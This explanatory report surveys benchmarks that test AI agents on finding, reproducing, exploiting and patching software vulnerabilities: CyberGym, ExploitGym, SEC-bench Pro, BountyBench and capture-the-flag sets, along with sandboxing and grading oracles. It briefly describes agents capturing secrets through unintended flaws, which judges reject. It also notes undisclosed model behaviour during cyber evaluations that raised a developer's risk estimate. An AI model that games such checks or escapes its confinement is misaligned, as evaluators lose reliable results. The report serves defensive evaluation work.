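# Testing how well AI finds software vulnerabilities: safe environments and results defenders can trust

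## Finding, reproducing and exploiting a vulnerability

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's messages or running their own code on somebody else's machine. Security researchers have long looked for these flaws by reading code and running automatic tools. AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task by issuing commands to a computer, now do this too. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in February 2026, more than all sources had reported in any one month of 2025. Researchers measure how well AI agents find vulnerabilities mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

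The phrase "finding a vulnerability" is used loosely for several different tasks that these benchmarks measure, and people misread many test results by treating them as one. An invented flaw will help to distinguish them.

### The life of one flaw

A program that displays pictures might read each picture's width and height from a short header at the start of the image file and use them without checking them. If the header specifies more pixels than the file contains, the program reads past the end of the memory that holds the file. Ordinary pictures never trigger this, so the flaw can remain in the code for years.

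Someone first has to discover the flaw. A careful reader of the code might see that a check is missing. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many random inputs, might happen to produce a file with a false header. Reading a little too far often has no visible effect, though, so testers usually pair the fuzzer with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks inside the program that typically halts it and reports the problem when a memory error occurs. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs both continuously on open-source software, and many benchmarks take their tasks from its archive. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025. As long as the maintainers of the image program don't know about the flaw, it is a zero-day. Once it becomes public, it normally receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the shared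 catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

Showing that a suspect line of code is wrong requires a proof-of-concept input, which reliably triggers the flaw. Here, that input is an image file with a false header that sets off the sanitizer every time. Reproducing a vulnerability means making such an input for a flaw that somebody else has already found. In the collection that Shi and colleagues assembled, the median proof-of-concept input is 523 bytes long, and the median project has more than 600,000 lines of code. Writing even a short input requires working out how data travels from the file to the faulty line, past every other check on the way.

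So far the flaw in the image reader has only caused a crash, and many real flaws never lead to anything worse. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability to do actual harm. Here, an attacker might get the image reader to include the stray memory in the picture it returns, and so learn something private. Running unauthorised code would be much harder. The attacker would probably need another flaw that allows writing to memory as well as reading it, and would have to get past the protections that operating systems and browsers include to stop such attacks.

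Finally, the maintainers write a patch. A good patch checks the number in the header against the file's actual length before reading anything, everywhere the program relies on that number. A poor one rejects only the file in the bug report, which leaves the mistake in place, or stops the crash by refusing all large pictures.

### Agents and the machines they run on

A language model by itself only produces text. To search code or run a program, it needs an agent harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic cycle. The model reads its memory and proposes a command, then the harness runs the command and adds the output to memory for the next round. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches the limit on rounds.

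The harness greatly affects the result. Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks in two harnesses. It produced a crashing input in 18.1% of tasks with Claude Code and 9.3% with the open-source OpenHands. They traced much of the difference to how the harnesses read files. OpenHands loaded whole files into the model's limited working memory, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. A score therefore measures the model and harness together.

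Testers confine the agent because it runs commands and handles hostile inputs. A container packages a program with its files and settings and isolates it from the rest of the machine, but it shares the kernel, the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own kernel, so it takes more computing resources but is generally harder to break out of. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used both. It ran ordinary programs and a browser engine in containers, and gave each connection to a Linux kernel target its own virtual machine. Containers were unsuitable for the kernel tasks because the agent would have been attacking the host's kernel.

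### Why one score cannot stand for four abilities

Shi and colleagues used 615 historical flaws to test roughly whether an agent that is good at discovery is also good at the rest. In one setting, the agent received a proof-of-concept input and the crash report and only had to write the patch. In the other, it received only the code.

| Model and harness | Patch written, flaw given | Crashing input made, flaw not given |
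|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 82.3% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% |

Opus 4.5 was the better model at patching vulnerabilities but the worse at finding them. Part of its shortfall came from the spending limit of $10 per task, which more than half of its runs hit. Without the limit, the share of tasks it completed from discovery to a working patch rose from 19.2% to 34.1%, still far below 82.3%. Newer models have narrowed the gap between patching and finding. On a larger set of 920 flaws, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1% at patching and 67.9% at producing a crash unaided.

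A test of "patching" can combine two abilities, stopping a crash and fixing the mistake that caused it. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of cases, but only about half of their patches also withstood other inputs that exploit the same mistake and left the program's normal behaviour intact. In one example, CVE-2022-1276, the part of mruby (a version of the Ruby programming language) that translates programs miscounted the values passed to a function, which later caused a crash in the part that runs the translated program. The agent added a check at the place of the crash, which stopped the crash but left the miscount uncorrected. The benchmark was deliberately built from flaws whose proper repair lies away from the crash, so "about half" should not be read as a rate for patching in general.

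Exploitation differs most from the other tasks. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the Firefox flaws it had reported, the model succeeded in two cases out of several hundred attempts, and only in a test set-up that lacked some of the browser's defences. Wang and colleagues gave agents 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it. With the standard protections off and two hours per task, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for 15 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access, for 157. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object to benchmarks that count a crash as a successful exploit. They split the path from reaching the faulty code to gaining full control into 16 steps, each with its own automatic check.

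Their objection has since gained support from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the developer's own tests before release. One test uses OSS-Fuzz projects and gives the models no hint of where a flaw might be. Three models triggered a memory error about equally often: Mythos 5.1 in 78.7% of trials, Mythos 5 in 80.0% and Opus 5 in 79.4%. But they reached the top grade, control over what the program executes next, 17, 13 and 4 times respectively, a difference that would have been missed if the grading had stopped at the crash.

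Finding a flaw can be harder than exploiting it. *BountyBench* (2025) scored detection, exploitation and patching separately on 40 flaws that had earned their finders a reward, and found that agents were strong at exploiting and patching but had difficulty detecting zero-days. Its targets were web applications, where a known flaw may be fairly simple to exploit; modern browsers have layers of defence against exploitation. Which task is harder also changes over time. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials on Anthropic's Firefox test, again without the browser's outer defences. Those 245 successes do not represent 245 different flaws, because the trials draw on a common pool of bugs, and nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes on the same test had used the same two.

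### Capture-the-flag puzzles

The early standard, the capture-the-flag challenge, measured none of these abilities separately. In capture-the-flag contests, which date back to the DEF CON hacker convention in 1993, players attack a deliberately vulnerable program or solve a related puzzle to recover a secret string, the flag. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) collected 200 such challenges from a university competition, and *Cybench* took 40 from four professional-level ones. Researchers liked these challenges because a computer can grade an answer by comparing two strings and because, as Ghanem (2025) noted in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, past contestants' results provide a human baseline. In 2024 the best model on *Cybench* solved 17.5% of the tasks, and no model working without hints solved one that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes; the hardest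 had taken almost 25 hours. By April 2026 Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the tasks that Anthropic ran, on each of ten attempts, and Anthropic judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative". Opus 4.6 had also reached 100%, though on *ExploitGym* it produced only 15 exploits to Mythos Preview's 157. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when strong models score at or near its maximum.

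Saturation misled people who were comparing current models. The research group Epoch AI explained in June 2026 that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to their ceiling, which helped hide a real difference in the ability to develop exploits. Capture-the-flag puzzles also had problems besides difficulty. Ghanem, who worked on the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests when it was still the AI Safety Institute, noted that players publish their solutions online, nearly all the targets run Linux, and hardly any include the monitoring that a real intruder would have to evade. AISI turned to simulated networks instead. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page listed two cybersecurity tests and no capture-the-flag score. Harder benchmarks can also become saturated, and Anthropic has already retired CyberGym, a large set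 of known flaws for models to reproduce, for that reason.

### Who acts on the results

Defenders, meaning anyone who must act on these results to protect systems, do not all need the same thing from them.

Software maintainers begin with triage, checking whether each reported flaw is real, new and serious, and then decide which to fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, received 112 reports from Anthropic's two-week search. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs, 22 of them security flaws. The evidence attached to each report matters more to a maintainer than a benchmark score. The Firefox team said it trusted the reports because they included small test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches.

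A security team inside a hospital or a bank rarely writes the software it protects, but it decides how fast to install patches, each of which takes effort and may break something. Exploitation is the AI ability most relevant to that decision, because a flaw that agents can readily turn into an attack leaves less time to patch than one that only crashes a program. Wang and colleagues list judging severity and prioritizing patches among the defensive uses of exploit tests.

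Developers' safety staff decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what restrictions. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its cyber abilities. Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, lets users search source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic regards as mostly defensive work. Safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to lack the source code. Such a rule requires tests that distinguish one ability from another. National agencies face similar decisions for a whole country. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models.

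### Validity, safety and credibility

A defender has three questions to ask about a test before relying on its result. One is whether the test is valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. An agent that crashes the image reader through an unrelated bug, or recalls the published fix from its training data, may score as well as one that understood the flaw.

Safety means avoiding harm to people outside the test. If the barriers around an agent fail, it may attack a stranger's computer. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. A successful test can also do harm if details of a zero-day leak before the software's maintainers have dealt with it.

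A result is credible if people outside the test have reason to believe it. A developer that tests its own model on private targets may be right about the results, but a bank's security team has no way to check them. When Anthropic ran *ExploitGym* for its September system card, the same model that wrote the exploits also judged whether they had used the intended flaw. The scores could still be correct, but an outsider has reason to want a second judge.

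These demands conflict. Publishing the targets and their solutions lets anyone repeat a test, but the next model may then learn the answers. Testing on live software with unknown flaws avoids this problem, but any flaws the model finds are real zero-days that somebody must keep secret and get fixed.

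## Test targets with known vulnerabilities

Most benchmarks avoid the problem of new zero-days by testing agents on flaws that maintainers have already fixed. Testers restore the version of the program from before the fix and check whether the agent can find or trigger the flaw. If it succeeds, users who have installed the update are not at risk.

A known-vulnerability target consists of an old version of a program that testers can build and run, an input that triggers the flaw, and a repaired version that the input does not affect. For the image reader described earlier, these would be the old source code, a picture with a false header, and the version that checks the header. If the agent's picture crashes both the old and repaired versions, the agent has probably found something other than the missing check. Researchers call independent knowledge of a target's flaws the ground truth.

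### Historical flaws and inserted flaws

Test targets can contain historical flaws, which programmers made by mistake and someone later found and fixed, or inserted flaws, which testers write into a program for the test. Historical flaws are realistic, but their fixes are public and so may be in a model's training data. Inserted flaws can be new to every model, and the testers know exactly where they are, but they may be unrealistic because whoever writes them has to guess what mistakes programmers make.

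In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA and completed in August 2025, teams built automatic systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had inserted into open-source programs. Sanitizers supplied the ground truth. *SEC-bench* (2025), a benchmark built from public CVE records, uses a similar method. An input counts if it triggers the expected sanitizer report, and a patch counts if the report then disappears.

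*AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the competing systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had inserted for the test. Inserting a flaw into a real program therefore gives testers one answer they are sure of, but not a complete list of the program's flaws.

### CyberGym

Historical flaws are easier to collect in bulk. For *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,507 of them from 188 open-source projects. All come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that keeps the input that caused each crash and reruns it on later versions of the program to see whether they still crash. OSS-Fuzz updates its copy of each project daily, so when a crash stops, the fix must be among the last day's changes. An older dataset, ARVO, had already packaged 1,368 of the flaws so that others could reproduce them. Wang, Shi and colleagues prepared the other 139 themselves, to include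 flaws disclosed as late as April 2025.

In the main task, the agent receives the source code from before the fix, a runnable copy of the program and a short description of the flaw. To write the descriptions, the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 rephrase the developers' note on each fix, then checked the wording by hand. A typical description is 24 words long and gives the kind of flaw, its cause and roughly where it is. The agent must return a proof-of-concept input. It can try out drafts, read the program's output and revise. The median reference input is only 259 bytes, but the median project has 387,491 lines of code.

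An agent reproduces a known flaw if its input triggers a sanitizer report in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. Wang, Shi and colleagues also counted inputs that trigger a report in the patched version, since these reveal either another flaw or an incomplete fix.

CyberGym tests reproduction rather than discovery because discovery depends heavily on luck. Fuzzing researchers recommend 30 runs of 24 hours each to measure it fairly, which would cost too much with AI agents. The main CyberGym score is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can find a flaw unaided. The agent's task is closer to that of someone who has read a security notice and wants to check, or attack, a machine that lacks the update.

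In 2025 the best combination of model and harness reproduced 11.9% of the flaws, mostly the simpler ones. The conference version of the paper (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a best success rate of about 20%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. The blog Tech Jack Solutions warns against putting these numbers on one chart, because Anthropic ran all 1,507 tasks once each, while the paper's later results come from a subset of 300. But the difference in sampling is unlikely to explain such a large rise. Anthropic has since retired the test, so the April score is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

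### From a fuzzer's archive to 920 tasks

CyberGym-E2E, which supplied the comparison of patching and finding above, extends the same idea to repairs. A patch that stops the crash may also break the program, so in addition to an old version and an input, Shi and colleagues had to find tests for every flaw that show whether the program still works. They built the targets in four steps and discarded candidates at each.

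They first found the commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed each flaw. OSS-Fuzz narrows the search to one day. They ran the crashing input on a version from the middle of that day, ruled out the half that could not contain the fix, and repeated this until one commit remained. They dropped a flaw if the developers' note on the commit was uninformative or if the commit seemed to address several unrelated problems.

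Next they rebuilt the program as it was just before and just after the fix, and ran the input on both versions. The input had to trigger the flaw in the earlier version but not in the later one. Candidates failed here if a version would not build, if the input did not produce these results, or if the last vulnerable version was more than ten commits before the fix. Many of the flaws come from older systems such as Ubuntu 16.04, on which today's agent software cannot run, so the researchers moved those programs to a newer system and made sure that the input still triggered the flaw only in the earlier version.

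In the third step, they gave a coding agent the repaired program and asked it to find, build and run the developers' own tests. The agent often failed because it could not resolve a compilation problem, found no tests, or changed the build scripts so heavily that the researchers rejected the result.

Finally, a human expert read the test scripts and their logs to check that the tests had run, that each script reported an error whenever a test failed, and that the tests covered the code around the flaw. If the agent had picked the wrong tests, the researchers told it what was wrong and had it try again.

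| Step | Share removed | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fixing commit | about half | about 1,400 |
| Rebuild both versions and run the input | about 15% | about 1,200 |
| Find and run the developers' tests | about a third | about 800 |
| Expert review | 26% | 615 |

Shi and colleagues kept the pipeline running after the first 615 tasks, and the collection grew to 920 flaws in 139 projects. The expert's review of test coverage takes more human time than any other part, and they hope to automate some of it.

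About one candidate in five became a task in the first round. Most of the flaws removed in the last two steps were real and reproducible, but their projects' tests were missing, failing or hard to run. The finished set therefore over-represents well-maintained projects. It probably over-represents self-contained fixes too, because the first filter removes fixes combined with other changes. The median fix edits seven lines in one file.

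### Graded hints

Testers can make the same target easier or harder by changing what they tell the agent. CyberGym has four levels. At level 0, the agent receives only the old code and may trigger any flaw in it. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a description of the flaw. Level 2 adds the crash report that the reference input produces, which lists the functions the program was executing, with file names and line numbers. Level 3 adds the developers' fix. In the 2025 experiments, agents reproduced far more flaws with the crash report or the fix than with the description alone.

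Graded hints help testers locate an agent's weakness. Suppose an agent fails on the image reader when told only that a size check is missing somewhere, but succeeds when given the crash report. It can evidently build a picture with a false header, so its difficulty is finding the faulty line among several hundred thousand others. Hints can also keep a benchmark useful for longer, since testers can withdraw them as models improve.

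*BountyBench* applies the idea to web applications and varies how much the agent is told about the flaw. At first the agent is told nothing, so its task resembles the search for a zero-day. The testers then add information step by step until they name the flaw and the agent only has to exploit it. A score from the middle of such a scale means little unless the testers also report what the agent knew.

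Even benchmarks without an official scale give the agent hints. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *SEC-bench Pro* that CyberGym's descriptions and the crash reports in the original *SEC-bench* can name the faulty function, which a real bug hunter would have to discover. Their benchmark withholds the mistake's location in the code and the input that triggers it, but the agent still learns which source files to examine, what class of flaw to look for and what type of crash to expect. Knowing the right files greatly narrows the search in a program with millions of lines.

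### Bounties as a measure of importance

Companies paid rewards, or bug bounties, of $10 to $30,485 for the 40 flaws in *BountyBench*. The flaws come from 25 systems, including Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. An old version of Lunary let any user delete another user's project because the code didn't check whether the person making the request had permission. A sanitizer would not detect this flaw, because the unauthorized deletion doesn't cause a memory error.

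The researchers had to build each target largely by hand. They installed the system with its servers and databases, turned the original bug report into an attack that a computer could run, and confirmed that the fix stopped it, writing a fix themselves if the report had none. They then added checks that the system still worked. For Lunary, a successful attack deletes a project from the old version's database but fails once the permission check is in place.

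A plain success rate counts a $10 flaw the same as a $30,485 flaw, while a total in bounty dollars gives more credit for finding the flaw the company valued more. Dollar totals also allow a rough comparison of what an agent could earn by defending and by attacking. In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's Codex CLI wrote successful patches for 90% of the flaws and successful exploits for 32.5%.

Bounties are an imperfect measure of importance because they depend on each company's budget and rules as well as on the flaw. The V8 part of *SEC-bench Pro* includes 86 flaws for which Google paid $1,540,750, an average of about $18,000, so even the highest bounty in *BountyBench* would not be far above a typical one there. Lee and colleagues also came across two new V8 flaws. Google fixed both but paid $20,000 for one and nothing for the other, although the unpaid flaw needed a much larger code change.

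### Browser engines and the Linux kernel

*SEC-bench Pro* consists of 344 historical flaws in very large programs that handle untrusted input. Of these, 103 are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, 104 are in SpiderMonkey, its counterpart in Firefox, and 137 are in the Linux kernel. Lee and colleagues started from public bug trackers and lists of flaws that attackers or contestants had exploited, and kept only reports that came with a working input and a link to the fix. Coding agents then rebuilt each old version and ran the input until the crash matched the original report. To guard against invented results, Lee and colleagues had a separate automatic check repeat the input several times on the vulnerable and repaired versions. Of the 450 V8 reports they started with, 103 remained after these steps.

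The agents had 90 minutes per flaw and instructions not to use fuzzers. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, solved 201 of the 344 tasks (58.4%). It did much better on the kernel (77.4%) than on V8 (47.6%) or SpiderMonkey (44.2%). Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how input reaches the flaw. Programs make requests to a kernel through a documented set of system calls, so the agent has to work out which calls to make and in what order. V8 and SpiderMonkey compile JavaScript as it runs and make assumptions about the code to speed it up. To reach a flaw in that process, the agent must write an ordinary-looking script that puts the engine into one particular internal state.

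Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Code, solved 106 tasks but ran out of time on 208. It solved 61.1% of the V8 tasks it finished, compared with 48.0% for GPT-5.5. That comparison overstates Opus 4.6's relative ability if the tasks it finished were the easier ones, and Lee and colleagues rightly keep the share of all tasks as their main result. They did not test newer Claude models because safeguards blocked the work in their set-up. The open-weight model GLM-5 solved 13 tasks. OpenAI has since adopted the benchmark for newer models, including GPT-5.6.

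The kernel tasks also show that testers have to specify who the attacker is for each target. An ordinary user can reach 98 of the 137 flaws, and the other 39 require administrator rights. In an earlier round, Lee and colleagues ran every input with administrator rights. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 73 of the flaws that ordinary users can reach, but 49 of those successes failed when repeated without administrator rights. The agent had triggered real errors, but its inputs would be useless to the attacker considered in the original report. The final results count an input only if it works with the rights that the flaw requires.

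### A real flaw that is not on the answer list

An agent searching the image reader might overlook the missing size check but find that a damaged colour table also crashes the program. That flaw is real, and a maintainer would want to know about it, but whether finding it counts as a pass depends on the benchmark.

An agent can pass CyberGym-E2E with a patch that does not stop the crash from the reference input. To pass, it must produce an input that crashes the program and a patch that stops that crash while the developers' tests still succeed. Shi and colleagues then check whether the patch also stops the reference crash, but only as a diagnosis. GPT-5.4 produced a working input and patch in 65.9% of the 920 tasks, but its patch stopped the reference crash in only 22.2%. For Opus 4.6 without a spending limit, the figures were 62.6% and 26.2%.

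GPT-5.4 did not necessarily find a different flaw in each of the remaining 43.7% of tasks. An agent that finds the listed flaw but repairs it too narrowly also fails the diagnostic check, and a single flaw can cause several different crashes. Shi and colleagues think many of these cases involve separate flaws, which is plausible because old versions of large programs often contain more than one.

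Lee and colleagues take the stricter view. In *SEC-bench Pro*, a crash must come from the target flaw, so an input that reveals an unrelated flaw fails the task, however valuable the discovery. *BountyBench* falls between the two approaches. In its detection task, an unlisted flaw counts if exploiting it makes one of the checks on the running system fail. Otherwise, the attack must stop working on a version in which the maintainers have fixed a known flaw.

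The better rule depends on the purpose of the test. The strict rule suits a test of whether an agent can reproduce a given flaw, since otherwise the agent could look for an easier one. The lenient rule gives a maintainer a more accurate picture of what an agent will find, but the score then depends on how many flaws the old code contains, which nobody knows. An answer list can be used to show that an agent missed a flaw, but a report that isn't on the list may still be correct.

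An unlisted flaw in an old version may not be a zero-day, because the maintainers may have fixed it since. Lee and colleagues therefore also run every input on the latest version of the program. This is how they identified the two new V8 flaws, along with one in SpiderMonkey that somebody else had already reported. Wang, Shi and colleagues likewise traced crashes in current software to 15 zero-days in 2025. The published version of their paper lists 34, along with 18 incomplete fixes for old flaws. Researchers who run benchmarks of historical flaws therefore need a plan for reporting new ones to maintainers.

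### Which flaws enter the collections

Every historical flaw in these collections is one that somebody found, fixed, recorded and could later reproduce. How it was found has the greatest effect on what a score means. OSS-Fuzz covers only projects whose developers choose to join, and all but one of the 139 projects in CyberGym-E2E are written mainly in C or C++, which leave much of memory management to the programmer. Five projects, including Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files, and the video software FFmpeg, supply 329 of the 920 flaws, so a model that is good at file formats has an advantage.

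Sanitizers narrow the choice further because they mainly detect memory errors. Errors like the one in the image reader are the most common kind in CyberGym, at 30.4% of the flaws, and another 19.0% involve values that the program never set. Missing permission checks like Lunary's do not appear, and neither do most of the flaws that let attackers insert commands into a website's database. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this restriction but argue that memory errors remain a leading source of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. That is a fair defence for browsers and operating systems, but a much weaker one for a hospital or bank concerned about a web application in Java or Python.

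Lee and colleagues raise another objection to fuzzer-based sets. A fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that feeds raw bytes into one part of the software, and tasks built from OSS-Fuzz include it. An agent may then succeed by altering the bytes fed to the harness, without understanding how outside data reaches the faulty code. The instructions in CyberGym-E2E give this objection some support, since they tell the agent to find the fuzzer's harness and work out how input bytes reach the program's functions. But the successful runs that Shi and colleagues describe involve much more than random alteration. In one, the agent read through the code of GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, found a faulty function and built a small file to reach it. *SEC-bench Pro* avoids ready-made harnesses, although 48 of its kernel flaws come from syzbot, Google's automatic fuzzing service for Linux.

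It is hard to say whether the bias makes agents look better or worse. A flaw that random inputs uncovered may also be easy for an agent to find. Current versions of the same programs should be harder, because developers have already fixed much of what fuzzers can find. A high score on old flaws could therefore overstate what an agent would find today. However, agents found the 34 CyberGym zero-days in current versions of projects that OSS-Fuzz had been testing continuously, which suggests that they can still find some flaws in heavily fuzzed programs.

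Shi and colleagues plan to add flaws in Python, Java, Rust and Go from CVE records and similar databases. Collecting the reports should be easier than writing checks for the flaws. A sanitizer can detect thousands of memory errors in the same way, but flaws in a program's logic each break a different rule. For Lunary, the *BountyBench* researchers had to write a check for whether one particular user's project had disappeared from the database.

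## Proof that the agent found the vulnerability

At the end of a run, an agent usually claims to have found a vulnerability. Testers cannot rely on this claim, so every benchmark has an oracle, the procedure that decides whether an answer counts as success. The check may be done by a few lines of code that compare two strings, or by an expert who spends a day on the agent's output. A score reflects only what the oracle checks, so two benchmarks built from the same known vulnerabilities can give quite different results.

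### The main kinds of oracle

| Oracle | What a pass shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Crash on the vulnerable version but not the patched one | The input triggers an error that the update removes | The update may remove several errors, and a crash may be harmless |
| Secret value behind a security barrier | The agent got past the barrier | The agent may have used any flaw, or a gap in the test set-up |
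| Developers' tests, for a patch | The program still does what the tests check | The tests may miss broken features, or the flaw itself |
| Human expert | Someone competent has followed the evidence and agrees | Experts are slow, expensive and sometimes unsure |
| Model as judge | A model that has read the record of the run agrees | The model makes mistakes, perhaps the same ones as the agent |

Benchmarks of historical flaws mostly check whether an input crashes the version of a program from before the fix but not the version after it. If only the old version crashes, something the maintainers changed must be responsible, but they sometimes change several things at once. For example, if an update that fixed the intended flaw in an image reader also repaired its handling of colour tables, a picture with a damaged colour table would pass the check without reaching the intended flaw. The comparison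 can also reject a correct answer when the fix is incomplete, because an input that reaches the intended flaw by another route crashes both versions.

OpenAI had trouble with this kind of oracle when it ran SEC-bench Pro, the set of flaws in browser engines. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public grader could not tell accurately enough whether the target's source files had caused the crash. OpenAI therefore had a second agent read the record of the run and check whether fixing those files made the input harmless. OpenAI suggested the same change to the benchmark's maintainer.

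A secret value is much harder to obtain by accident. The testers put a random string where only someone who has broken the program's security rules can read it, and the agent passes by submitting the string. The agent can't realistically guess the string, and if the testers generate a new one for each run, it can't recall it from a published solution either. But the string doesn't show how the agent reached it. The check also gives no credit for partial success. An agent that makes the image reader leak another user's data scores zero if reaching the secret requires running unauthorised code, even though such a leak does real harm.

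Lee and Brumley's 16-step scale in ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress on 41 known flaws in V8, according to Epoch AI. When OpenAI ran the test, it made five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if any attempt achieved full control. Otherwise, it counted the distinct steps demonstrated across the attempts and divided by 16. An agent that completed six steps in one attempt and two different ones in another would score 8/16, or 50%. Each step needs its own automatic check, which is practical for V8 alone but would be laborious for a benchmark covering many unrelated programs.

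Testers usually run the developers' own tests to see whether a patch has damaged the program. But a patch that makes an image reader refuse all large pictures will pass if no test includes a large picture. Testers also rerun the crashing input, but *PatchBench* found that patches that stop that input from causing a crash often leave the underlying mistake in place.

Human experts can notice problems that nobody wrote a check for. In one of OpenAI's own assessments, GPT-6 Astra searched a widely used browser for unknown flaws and had a working exploit after 29 hours. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the version people use. A check that only required the agent to retrieve a secret string would have missed this and given the exploit full marks. OpenAI asked the model to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

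Experts can also give outsiders some assurance about a developer's tests. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench, then gave all the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. But transcripts can be long. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful runs averaged 257 calls to the model, each of which may include code and program output. Testers increasingly have another model read the transcripts.

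### ExploitGym's two checks

ExploitGym combines a secret value with a model as judge. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Nico Schiller had begun a prototype at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany when a member of the CyberGym team gave a talk there, and the two found that their groups had similar plans. The two groups published the benchmark about three months after starting work on it.

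Its 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the fix. It must turn the input into an exploit that runs unauthorised code on a separate target machine. The agent can send requests to the target as an outsider would, and can reset it after a failed attempt.

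Each target holds a freshly generated secret that the agent has no legitimate way to read, so reading it shows that the exploit worked. A crash would prove nothing, since the agent starts with a crashing input. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the ordinary programs without sanitizers, because sanitizers would have stopped every exploit at its first memory error.

This works only if the testers block every way to get the secret without exploiting a memory error. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the convenience functions that can read files from the stand-alone version of V8. They also excluded programs such as mruby, whose input is a script that can issue commands, because an agent could have used such a script to get the secret.

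For a run to count, the agent must capture the secret, and it must do so by exploiting the intended flaw. A second AI agent, the judge, checks which flaw was used by examining the full record of the run, the task materials and every file the first agent produced. It rejects the run if the first agent exploited a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. Wang and colleagues used an agent as the judge because it may have to search a long record and compare several files, which a single question to a model would not allow.

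The second check removed more than a third of the apparent successes in the May 2026 results:

| Model | Secrets captured | Successes counted | Share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 77.8% |

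GPT-5.5 captured almost as many secrets as Mythos Preview, but it was 37 tasks behind after the judge removed 90 of its runs and 69 of Mythos Preview's. The choice of oracle affects other comparisons too. GPT-5.5 captured more than three times as many secrets as GPT-5.4 but had only about twice as many counted successes. Opus 4.6 captured twice as many secrets as Gemini 3.1 Pro but had only three more counted successes.

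Neither check shows why an agent failed. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a flaw was not exploitable. They may sometimes have been right, because Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task.

### How far the judges can be trusted

When a model judges whether another model succeeded, its judgments need checking too. Wang and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, with human experts. Two of the researchers independently labelled 59 runs in which an agent had captured the secret, drawn from different agents and all three kinds of target, and then settled their disagreements. They dropped one run that neither could decide on. The agent had used the intended flaw in 30 of the remaining 58 runs and had not in the other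 28.

The Codex judge agreed with the human labels on all 58 runs and the Claude judge on 56. With such an even split, a judge that guessed would be right about half the time, so Wang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For the Claude judge, observed agreement was 0.966 and chance agreement about 0.502:

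κ = (0.966 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.93

These results are good, but the sample is fairly small. A judge with a true error rate of 5% would get all 58 right about one time in twenty.

Both of the Claude judge's errors inflated the score, because it accepted exploits of unrelated bugs. It was also the only judge for the runs that Anthropic helped with, those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If it accepted 2 in 28 unrelated exploits there too, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes should not have counted. Even if it accepted a quarter of such exploits, about 23 successes should not have counted, and Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5. The ranking of the top two is therefore fairly safe, but Mythos Preview's exact total is uncertain.

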